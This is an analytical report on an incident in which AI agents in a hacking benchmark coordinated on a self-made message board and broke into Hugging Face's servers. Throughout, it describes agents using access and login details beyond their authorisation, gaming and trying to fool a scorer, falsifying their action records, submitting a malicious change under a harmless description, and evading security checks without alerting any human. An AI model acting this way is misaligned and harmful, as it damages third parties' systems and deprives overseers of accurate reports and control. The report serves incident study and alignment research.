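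Some agents also changed course when a project stopped looking useful. The board's most active coordinator sent agents into Hugging Face to find out whether its servers also hosted the ExploitGym programs. They found no sign that it did, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, much as a mouse that only wanted cheese would ignore a path that no longer led to any. However, the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget, the limit on how much work each agent could do.

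A second agent had come up with several risky experiments to learn about the scorer. When its own run was nearly over, it prepared to try one itself. But it was more than 90% sure that the board's existing cheat would pass, and it thought the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result, so it called off the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. A model that was only playing the part of a devoted team member should have run the experiment anyway.

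In the most quoted statistic, over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off. They shared a strong tendency, but the statistic doesn't show what it was. Nearly all of them were copies of one model in nearly the same situation, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 533 different people. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had shown that the way in worked. That rise would be expected if the agents were pursuing a goal and saw a new opportunity, but also if they were following a crowd.

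The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR looked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but it found many and saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the test. In AISI's case, by contrast, Mythos 5 wrote that its victims were simulated. The agents' statements rule out the simplest role-following explanation, that they thought attacking Hugging Face was their job, though they could still have been playing characters who break rules.

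### Owners, coordinators and vetoes

OpenAI gave the agents no job titles. The agents chose their own names, often after their tasks, and created their own positions. An "owner" was in charge of a shared resource or a line of work, and coordinators handed out assignments. An agent could post a "hold" to make others wait or a "veto" to stop a proposal.

The most active coordinator had taken over its work from the board's founder. Both had the same ExploitGym task, but the coordinator had far more budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes. Shapiro's account of shared plans allows for this kind of handover. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true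 share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

These conventions affected what agents did. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned, thanked the other agent for taking over, and said it would hold off on making changes. The two agents adjusted to each other roughly as Bratman's account of acting together requires.

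Following such rules is also a sensible way to pursue a goal, because hundreds of agents using the same route into a network would get in one another's way, and holds prevented some of this. The better evidence for role-following comes from agents that deferred to the board when they had little obvious reason to. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Another had obtained login details for a cloud service and concluded that it was free to try them because nobody had posted a hold on the board. It treated the board as the authority on what it was allowed to do, although the board had no authority over somebody else's account.

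A third agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. It wrote, "We should obey collective," but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours, which suggests that obedience was not its only concern.

In other cases the conventions were little more than a formality. One agent announced a risky plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead. Cotra told Dwarkesh that the investigators did not at first know how much of the talk of holds and vetoes was functional and how much was "weird play-acting". They became convinced only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they could see which agents had written and read each message and trace how projects had developed.

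METR noted that agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions. An agent that received an order to attack would then be in a similar position to the analyst at Irregular's mock company. This could explain why many agents joined a project, but not how the project began. The first message on the board was a request for help, and no person had told the coordinator to send out its many assignments.

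### The reasons agents gave for joining

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. The reading agents tagged every reason for joining that they found in each transcript.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
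| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

Agents could have more than one tag and averaged between three and four. At least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common tags, so those two counts are weak evidence of which motive mattered more. The AI analysts also picked a main motive for each agent. They chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%, but these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had judged them.

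Only 25 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so direct orders do not seem to explain why most agents joined. At least 22 of those 25 also expressed interest in the scorer, so hardly any agents seem to have joined only because another agent told them to. Of the 21 agents that talked about helping others, at least 18 also expressed interest in the scorer.

Imitation is harder to rule out because there was no tag for it. An agent might join because everyone else had, then write down a better-sounding reason. Cotra said many agents had no particular reason in mind and saw only a popular project they could take part in, which Patel compared to joining a riot. One agent gave both the task and its peers as reasons: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

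The choice of sample may make imitation look more likely than it was for the agents that started the attack, because an agent arriving on the board by the busiest hour would have found the attack well under way. The table also lacks a comparison group, because nobody has published tags for the established agents that did not join (up to about 50 of 533). If those agents wrote about the scorer just as often, an interest in the scorer would not explain why the others joined.

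METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. The table is good evidence that nearly all these agents wrote about the scorer around the time they joined, but weak evidence about what made them join.

### Risking their own tasks

Several of the board's projects needed volunteers willing to fail. One experiment could produce information only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could not use the result. Another required an agent to disable, probably permanently, the program it was supposed to break into. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part.

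An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had no reason to volunteer. But many volunteers thought they had been poisoned and would fail anyway. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By its own estimate it had almost nothing to lose, but that does not explain why it made the sacrifice, since only the other agents stood to gain.

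When the agent that wrote about obeying the collective tried to delay, another agent reminded it that it was already poisoned, said the result would save hundreds, and asked it to honour its commitment. In its chain of thought, the first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away the rest of its budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It also reasoned that the result would be valuable to many others. It seems to have decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did.

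This agent's reasons included keeping a promise and producing the best result for the group. A loyal team member might keep the promise however little it helped the group, while one pursuing the group's success should volunteer only when the benefit is large enough. Cotra thinks the agents behaved more like an agent pursuing the group's success, because they tended to accept a loss when it would help the others a lot and decline when it would help only a little. She was describing examples the investigators had found, not an experiment that varied the benefit.

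Cotra (2026) lists this altruism in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* as one of five things she had been wrong about before the investigation. The agents also shared discoveries freely and did not seem to free-ride, though a few bargained for help in return. One wrote that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to the others, but it also noted that the task instructions did not include helping each other and that the board was risky.

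Patel suggested a less noble explanation, that training may have given groups of agents a shared reward. An agent trained this way might help its peers for the same reason it tries to pass tests. If so, "my own task" may not describe the agent's goal, and some of the apparent sacrifices would be ordinary pursuit of a goal the group shared.

### What the agents would not do

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using login details it should not have had. Such cases were rare, and ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did.

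In one case, an agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask politely for access to a private dataset. It judged that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, apparently the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed.

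If the agents had cared only about the score, they should have asked only whether the email would work. The idea that they were playing security testers fits somewhat better, because the rules for real security tests often allow attacks on machines but forbid deceiving staff. But those rules also forbid attacking a company that has not agreed to the test. Alternatively, safety training may have made the model more averse to manipulating a person than to breaking into a server, and an agent can pursue a goal while having such limits on its methods.

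No agent warned a human. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. One reasoned that reporting some exposed login details was not part of its task, though Patel pointed out that attacking Hugging Face was not part of it either. Another wrote that it had no user to notify, although the agents had open access to the internet by then and could have sent an email. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead. One that saw a private key in some logs, for example, urged the other agents to contain the problem.

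The same investigation found many agents planning how to get past automatic security checks and very few planning how to deceive a person. METR's summary gives a representative example of the worst cases, in which an agent submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description. If the agents had been conspiring to keep a secret from people, they should have thought about those people more often. They may have stayed silent mainly because they never considered telling a person. This fits a narrow focus on the score, and it also fits the role of a team member who takes problems to the team.

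### How far the chain of thought shows motives

Most of this evidence consists of what agents wrote to themselves. One unusual reason to trust it is that METR found no sign that any agent tried to disguise its reasoning. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and they wrote openly about cheating. The records of their actions are less reliable, because many agents tried to alter them. At least 96 transcripts contain entries that agents deliberately falsified, though all the known examples were small tests.

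A chain of thought can be honest and still not show what caused a model's behavior. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, so a reader would usually have mistaken some other reason for the real one. Mythos 5's chain of thought was similarly misleading, since the model kept attacking after Järviniemi and colleagues gave it strong evidence that its supposedly simulated victim was real.

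How much this matters depends on what the agents used the writing for. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't easily run a project for several days that way, because it has to keep track of what it has tried and what it plans to do next. When an agent writes that it needs to know how the scorer works, then searches for scorers, reports what it finds and builds on the results, its actions support what it wrote. This is why the agents' interest in the scorer is the best-supported motive in the investigation.

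Statements that only justify a decision deserve less trust. The volunteer's "Sacrifice rational" came after other agents had urged it to go ahead, so it may have given in to them and found a reason afterwards. Similarly, an agent mentioned both its impossible task and its peers before continuing, but these may not be why it continued. Finding out would require removing one of those reasons and seeing whether the agent still continued.

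The chain of thought is also weak evidence on whether the agent was playing a character. A model playing a ruthless competitor would write the plans of one and, if it played the part well, carry them out. Even an accurate record of the agent's planning would show what result it was working towards, but not whether it would pursue that result in another role.

### The limits of the investigation

The investigators could not run that sort of test because OpenAI had shut down the internal research model after the attack, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it would be an imperfect substitute because it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Cotra considers the shutdown a natural response to legal and public pressure but a loss to science, because researchers could have run controlled tests on the model under tighter security.

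Such tests might have answered Patel's suggestion that a prompt about hacking might put every copy of a model into the same mischievous frame of mind. If so, the attack would be largely role-following. Cotra replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence for this and that the impossible tasks seemed more important, partly because OpenAI had described an agent that cheated on an impossible task in biology. She added that the hacking theme might still matter and that finding out would require repeating the exercise with different tasks.

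Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes, including inventing differences between two datasets, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it failed to make clear that the malicious change with the harmless-sounding description was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

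This sympathy could distort the evidence in either direction. An analyst that accepts an agent's account of itself may describe an accidental discovery as planned, or a break-in as an approved assignment. METR warns that the analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. It did not notice the analysts lying, but says its methods could not have reliably detected lies.

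The data were fairly complete by the end. On the second visit, the investigators estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind only about 30% of the relevant messages, so they asked for more. On the third, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. They still had no record of some activity, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

Some critics say an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had occurred. It could also remove any non-public information. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when choosing some of its wording, though it stands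 by its findings. Patel complained that the investigators had examined only one part of the incident, and not the most alarming part. Later in July, agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own computers.

These restrictions weaken the evidence about causes, because the investigators could see what the agents wrote in one week but not how the model behaved at other times. The evidence of collaboration is no weaker, since the agents' messages are hard to explain without it.

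### Disputes over the language of motives

Patel's article about the attack, published on his website, Dwarkesh, described successive groups of agents as civilizations. Many readers objected that he was treating software as if it were human. He answered that people can call it matrix multiplication if they like, but words such as "motive" and "collaboration" help predict what these systems do. Cotra defended the same view with Dennett's intentional stance. She argued that people say a company wants to make a profit or a pig wants food, and that they could not describe the agents' projects briefly without talking about goals.

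Both of them accept part of the objection. Cotra compares the agents to ants, which want things but are far more cooperative than people and want very different things. A test score may matter far more to a model that was repeatedly rewarded for its scores in training than to a person, who would hardly commit a crime for one. Calling the agents goal-directed therefore does not imply that they feel ambition or loyalty as people do.

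They also disagree with many of their readers about how serious the attack was. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this was her personal judgement and not a finding of the investigation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which came out before the investigators published, reports the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face look more like the first kind. When they lost access on 13 July, one decided to wait for the service to recover, and another politely told the board that its login details no longer worked.

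The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, saw the findings as confirmation. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he wrote that the same events would have seemed "too on the nose" in a story. Many researchers had predicted that goal-seeking systems would gather resources, work together and cheat. But language models may have learned this story from those published predictions and from much older novels with similar plots, and experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that this could make them more likely to act it out. The resemblance Mowshowitz noticed is therefore to be expected both if the agents were pursuing a score and if they were partly acting out a familiar story.

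## What training records and changed instructions show about causes

METR's investigation did not cover the agents' training. OpenAI searched the training records itself, reviewing chains of thought and outputs from millions of past training and test runs. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The same report shows that agents had been engaging in milder versions of the same behavior since May.

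### What training had rewarded

The internal research model is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deliberately trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had accidentally rewarded it for breaking out of the limits set for it.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a way into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to put a particular timestamp on a post on a practice social media site, although the site offered no way to set one. It searched its surroundings until it found a way to take control of the machine, then changed the time. It also received a high score.

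Some training tasks had no permitted solution because of unstable infrastructure or small configuration errors. According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and in at least one run this kind of probing also became more common. Most of the cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website.

These records are good evidence that training had strengthened a tendency to take forbidden routes. They only partly explain July's events, because none of OpenAI's training examples involves hiding anything. An agent that had learned only to take answers would have submitted a flag as soon as it could calculate one. The agents in July instead spent days trying to make their flags look honestly earned, apparently because of what they believed about the scorer.

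### The first message boards

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the internal software store asking for a copy. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity.

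OpenAI found that agents often wrote to shared places to store something for themselves or to test a system, rather than to send a message. Agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, while the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply. The sharp rise Forlini reported therefore applies only to the more serious kind.

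Heavy use by agents brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new board using a different method. The old notes were presumably gone, so the agents can't just have been copying what they read. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed, which suggests that they had learned the idea in training. But the agent that left the note on 12 May seems to have thought of it without an example, and another agent with a blocked task and a shared store might do the same.

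### Strangers as subagents

OpenAI trains its models to use an official collaboration tool, which lets an agent launch a few subagents, divide work among them and exchange messages. OpenAI believes the message boards arose because agents generalised from this training, where working with others helped, to channels nobody had given them.

A more specific hypothesis is that the agents treated strangers as subagents or as the orchestrator. Agents using the official tool share one task, so it makes sense for them to trust a message, accept an assignment or sacrifice one agent's work for the common result. On the board, each agent had its own task. Agents that carried their training over to the board would accept orders from strangers and volunteer for ruinous experiments, as some did. They would be following a role, but with agents who didn't share their task.

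Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. A few agents bargained for help, and one wrote that helping the others wasn't part of its instructions. The system of owners, holds and vetoes also looks more like a committee than an orchestrator with a handful of subagents.

To test whether agents treat strangers as subagents, researchers could show them the same request from different senders: a subagent they had launched, an agent with an unrelated task, another company's model, or a person. If they do, the first two senders should get much the same response. If agents only seek useful information, they should read all the notes and ignore requests that don't help them. To test whether the official tool is the source of this behavior, researchers could train two small models identically except for the tool, then give both an impossible task and a shared store.

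### Impossible tasks and long runs

No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

Some of the tasks that were never solved may be very hard rather than impossible. The figure is also difficult to reconcile with the benchmark creators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Either that estimate is too high or models have reached some correct answers by cheating.

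Agents with solvable tasks had the same hacking theme but seldom brought their tasks to the board, which is strong evidence that the theme alone didn't put the agents in a mischievous mood. The link with unsolved tasks fits the pursuit of a goal, because an agent with a goal looks for another route when the usual one is blocked. It also fits the role of a worker who never gives up, or a trained habit of probing whenever the tools don't work.

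OpenAI also found that agents with a higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model may write while working, were more likely to join the board. OpenAI chose the setting, so it is harder to argue that joining the board caused the extra writing. But longer runs give agents more chances to find the board by chance. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of finding it each hour, about 10% of agents would find it within 10 hours and 39% within 50, without becoming any more determined.

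OpenAI could separate opportunity from determination by calculating what share of the agents that had not yet joined did so each hour. A constant rate would point to opportunity. If the rate jumped after agents concluded that their tasks were impossible, that would point to the failure more than the time spent working. Agents on unsolved tasks also tend to work longer, so the two correlations partly measure the same thing.

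### The hundred-fold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. The company compared the generic prompts it uses for testing research models with the set-up its customers get. OpenAI reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. It gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding agent, and calls those experiments preliminary.

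Most of the break-ins disappeared when the instructions changed but the task stayed the same. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the causes of the attack, and it seems to favour role-following. An agent behaves according to the role it takes itself to have, whether that is a customer's coding assistant or a hacker in a bare hacking exercise.

However, the Codex prompt also tells the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. An employee who refrains from bribery once her manager forbids it can still badly want to win the contract. The agents may likewise have kept pursuing the flag by permitted means. To find out, we would need to know how much effort they put into those means, which OpenAI doesn't report.

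A third explanation is that a set-up resembling a commercial product makes the agent expect someone to check its work. If the agent wants the checker's approval, it would behave well under the production prompt and badly wherever it thought the checks were weak.

The experiment can't decide between these explanations because the prompt and the harness changed together. An experimenter could change one thing at a time, starting from the original set-up:

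| Change | Break-ins should fall if the agents... |
|---|---|
| Call the agent a customer's coding assistant, but state no limits | follow the role they are given |
| Keep the hacking role, but state the limits | pursue the flag and respect explicit limits |
| State no limits, but say that a reviewer reads every command | want the reviewer's approval |
| Keep the old prompt, but use the production harness | depend on the tools, or on cues in the software |

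The second row would not be conclusive, because a stated limit can become part of the role. AISI's work gives some idea of the likely result. An explicit instruction prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks on the software maintainer, although the model still had its hacking task.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't give the rates, the number of runs or which model it used, and it had stopped running the internal research model by 25 July. "Can drop" may describe the best case. Even a hundred-fold drop might not prevent a similar attack. If 10% of 20,000 agents would otherwise break out, a hundred-fold drop still leaves 20 that do, and in July one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in.

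### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's output.

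Simply telling the model what the grader likes would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training, in these steps:

1. They chose a pair of harmless alternatives in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including style guides and transcripts of meetings, in which the grader prefers one alternative and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
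3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each alternative appeared.

The two authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models often inferred that the others would share it. A model that aimed to please users might therefore adopt the grader's style for the users' sake. The documents described what each authority preferred but not how AI systems behaved, so that the model had no example to imitate.

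The result is a gap between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often one alternative, say single quotes, appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader likes that alternative and the other authority does not, and $q$ is how often it appears in the work of the copy with the opposite beliefs. The researchers use log odds to compare common and rare habits on one scale. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the other authority's.

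To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a version had been trained to please. It partly failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training.

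They then applied the method to four snapshots, or checkpoints, from the reinforcement learning of o3, an older OpenAI model, none of which had safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

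In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the gap calculated from the rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
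| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's usual rate of breaking its promise, so the documents about task completion did little to make the model less honest. The other documents had a larger effect, because they led a model that usually broke its promise to usually keep it. A developer who saw only the 9% might think the model had learned to value honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

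Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat for high scores. The model's belief about the grader shifted its behaviour on one coding preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For a second open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The result may not hold for every model. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The post was a project for a training course, and OpenAI's training differs in ways outsiders can't see. But the finding suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek the grader's approval.

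### Why training might favour approval

A trait can spread in training without helping the agent succeed. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at some task include leaving a note in a shared folder. The notes have no effect on success, but careful attempts succeed more often and also include notes more often. As a result, 60% of the attempts with notes succeed, compared with 40% of those without. If training made the agent imitate its successful attempts, notes would appear in 60% of the next round.

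*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the reward and bars mark averages. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, which gives the rise of 10 percentage points. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on reward rose when it was correlated with whatever did, and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

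The growth of probing and note-sharing during OpenAI's training therefore doesn't prove that either one earned the rewards, since both may have spread along with persistence. OpenAI could test this by comparing attempts at the same task with and without notes, then blocking the notes to see whether scores fall.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026, Apollo Research, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research) offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training should produce something broader than a collection of habits. Its results suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

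Training on more kinds of task might favour a general habit of working out what the grader will reward over habits specialised to each task. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 rounds of training equally among the kinds of task. Each specialised habit gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 rounds if there are 1,000. The general habit can help in all 10,000 rounds in both cases. OpenAI's examples from training range from spreadsheets and protein data to software and social media, so its models may have been trained on enough kinds of task for this to apply. Testing this would require a version of the internal research model with narrower training, and nobody has published one.

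### A goal, a role or a habit

Alexander Meinke, who worked on both Apollo papers, thinks the Hugging Face attack came from pursuing reward and not from a rewarded habit. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), he argues that training can't have rewarded hacking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have worked out for themselves that it would help their scores. He distinguishes this from ordinary reward hacking, such as when a simple game-playing program with no concept of reward earned points by driving a boat in circles.

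OpenAI's records weaken this argument. Training had rewarded agents for getting into places they weren't meant to reach. In May, an agent in training used exposed login details to search Hugging Face for a missing file, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this earned a reward. The step from these acts to the July attack is large, but smaller than Meinke implies. His better evidence is the agents' long effort to fool a scorer that wasn't checking, because the published records don't show that training rewarded this.

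The experiments on o3 are hard to explain by habit alone. A model with a fixed habit of using double quotes should keep using them whatever it believes about the grader, but the late checkpoints tended to switch when that belief changed. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation when deciding whether a system is an agent, so seeking the grader's approval meets at least one test for being a goal.

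Following the grader could still be part of a role. Someone sitting an exam tries to please the examiner, and stops when the exam is over. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model may similarly think about graders on tasks that resemble its training and about users in ordinary conversation. An experimenter could present the same programming task as an exam, a favour to a friend or paid work, without changing the instilled belief about the grader. If the model followed the grader only in the exam, the role would explain much of its behaviour.

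The method also doesn't show why a model wants approval. The model may want it for its own sake, or as a way to protect another aim, such as avoiding retraining. Either kind of model would follow the grader while it was watching. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possibilities, including an AI that wants developers to deploy it whether or not it earns a reward. Such a model might have declined to attack Hugging Face, because a scandal would make its deployment less likely.

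Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models in terms of patterns, which are computations that particular situations trigger and that training strengthens or weakens. In these terms, goals, roles and habits differ in degree. A habit is a pattern that responds to a narrow cue and always produces the same act. A pattern that responds to many situations with whatever act seems likely to score well is much closer to a goal. The July agents seem to have had both kinds of pattern.

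The distinction affects whether penalising agents for leaving notes will stop them. A penalty may well remove a habit, but a model that seeks approval may learn only that this grader penalises notes, and go back to leaving them when it predicts that nobody will object.

### Investigating causes after an incident

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. It calls this follow-up work "model forensics". In the shutdown experiments, for example, clearer instructions ended most of the resistance.

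On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, METR published a proposal called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In its August investigation, METR could neither run the model behind most of the attack nor analyse that model's training data.

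*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sorts possible causes into factors in the system, such as its training data, factors in the context, such as a misleading prompt, and "cognitive" factors, such as misunderstanding a request. It also recommends that companies keep the logs and other records needed to tell them apart. In the Hugging Face case, the rewarded probing belongs to the first group, the impossible tasks and the message board to the second, and the mistaken belief about the scorer to the third. The framework helps investigators avoid overlooking a cause, but one factor can produce another. For example, training may have made the agents suspicious of scorers.

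### Experiments on peers, training and beliefs

Researchers could test the message board in a sealed copy of OpenAI's environment. Some agents would find an empty store, some a store containing useful facts, and some the same facts with requests for help. If agents with the empty store kept starting boards, they would not need peers to prompt them. If as many agents joined when the store held only facts as when it also held requests, they would be joining because the board was useful to them.

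OpenAI could test the effect of training by running checkpoints from before and after 12 May on the same impossible tasks. If only the later checkpoints started boards, that would support a trained disposition, although their greater general capability could also explain the difference. A stronger test would be to retrain a model from an early checkpoint without the episodes that had rewarded probing or improvised messages. If the model still attacked, those episodes were not necessary for the behavior. It might have found the attack by reasoning about its task, or learned the tendency elsewhere in training.

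The most direct test of the agents' stated motive would build on Højmark and colleagues' method. Researchers would train one copy of a model to believe that ExploitGym's scorer checks only the flag, and another to believe that the scorer also looks for cheating. Both would get the same hacking role, board and impossible tasks. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to fool the scorer, the first copy should submit its calculated flag and stop. If it broke in anyway, the role, its peers or a habit would be a better explanation.
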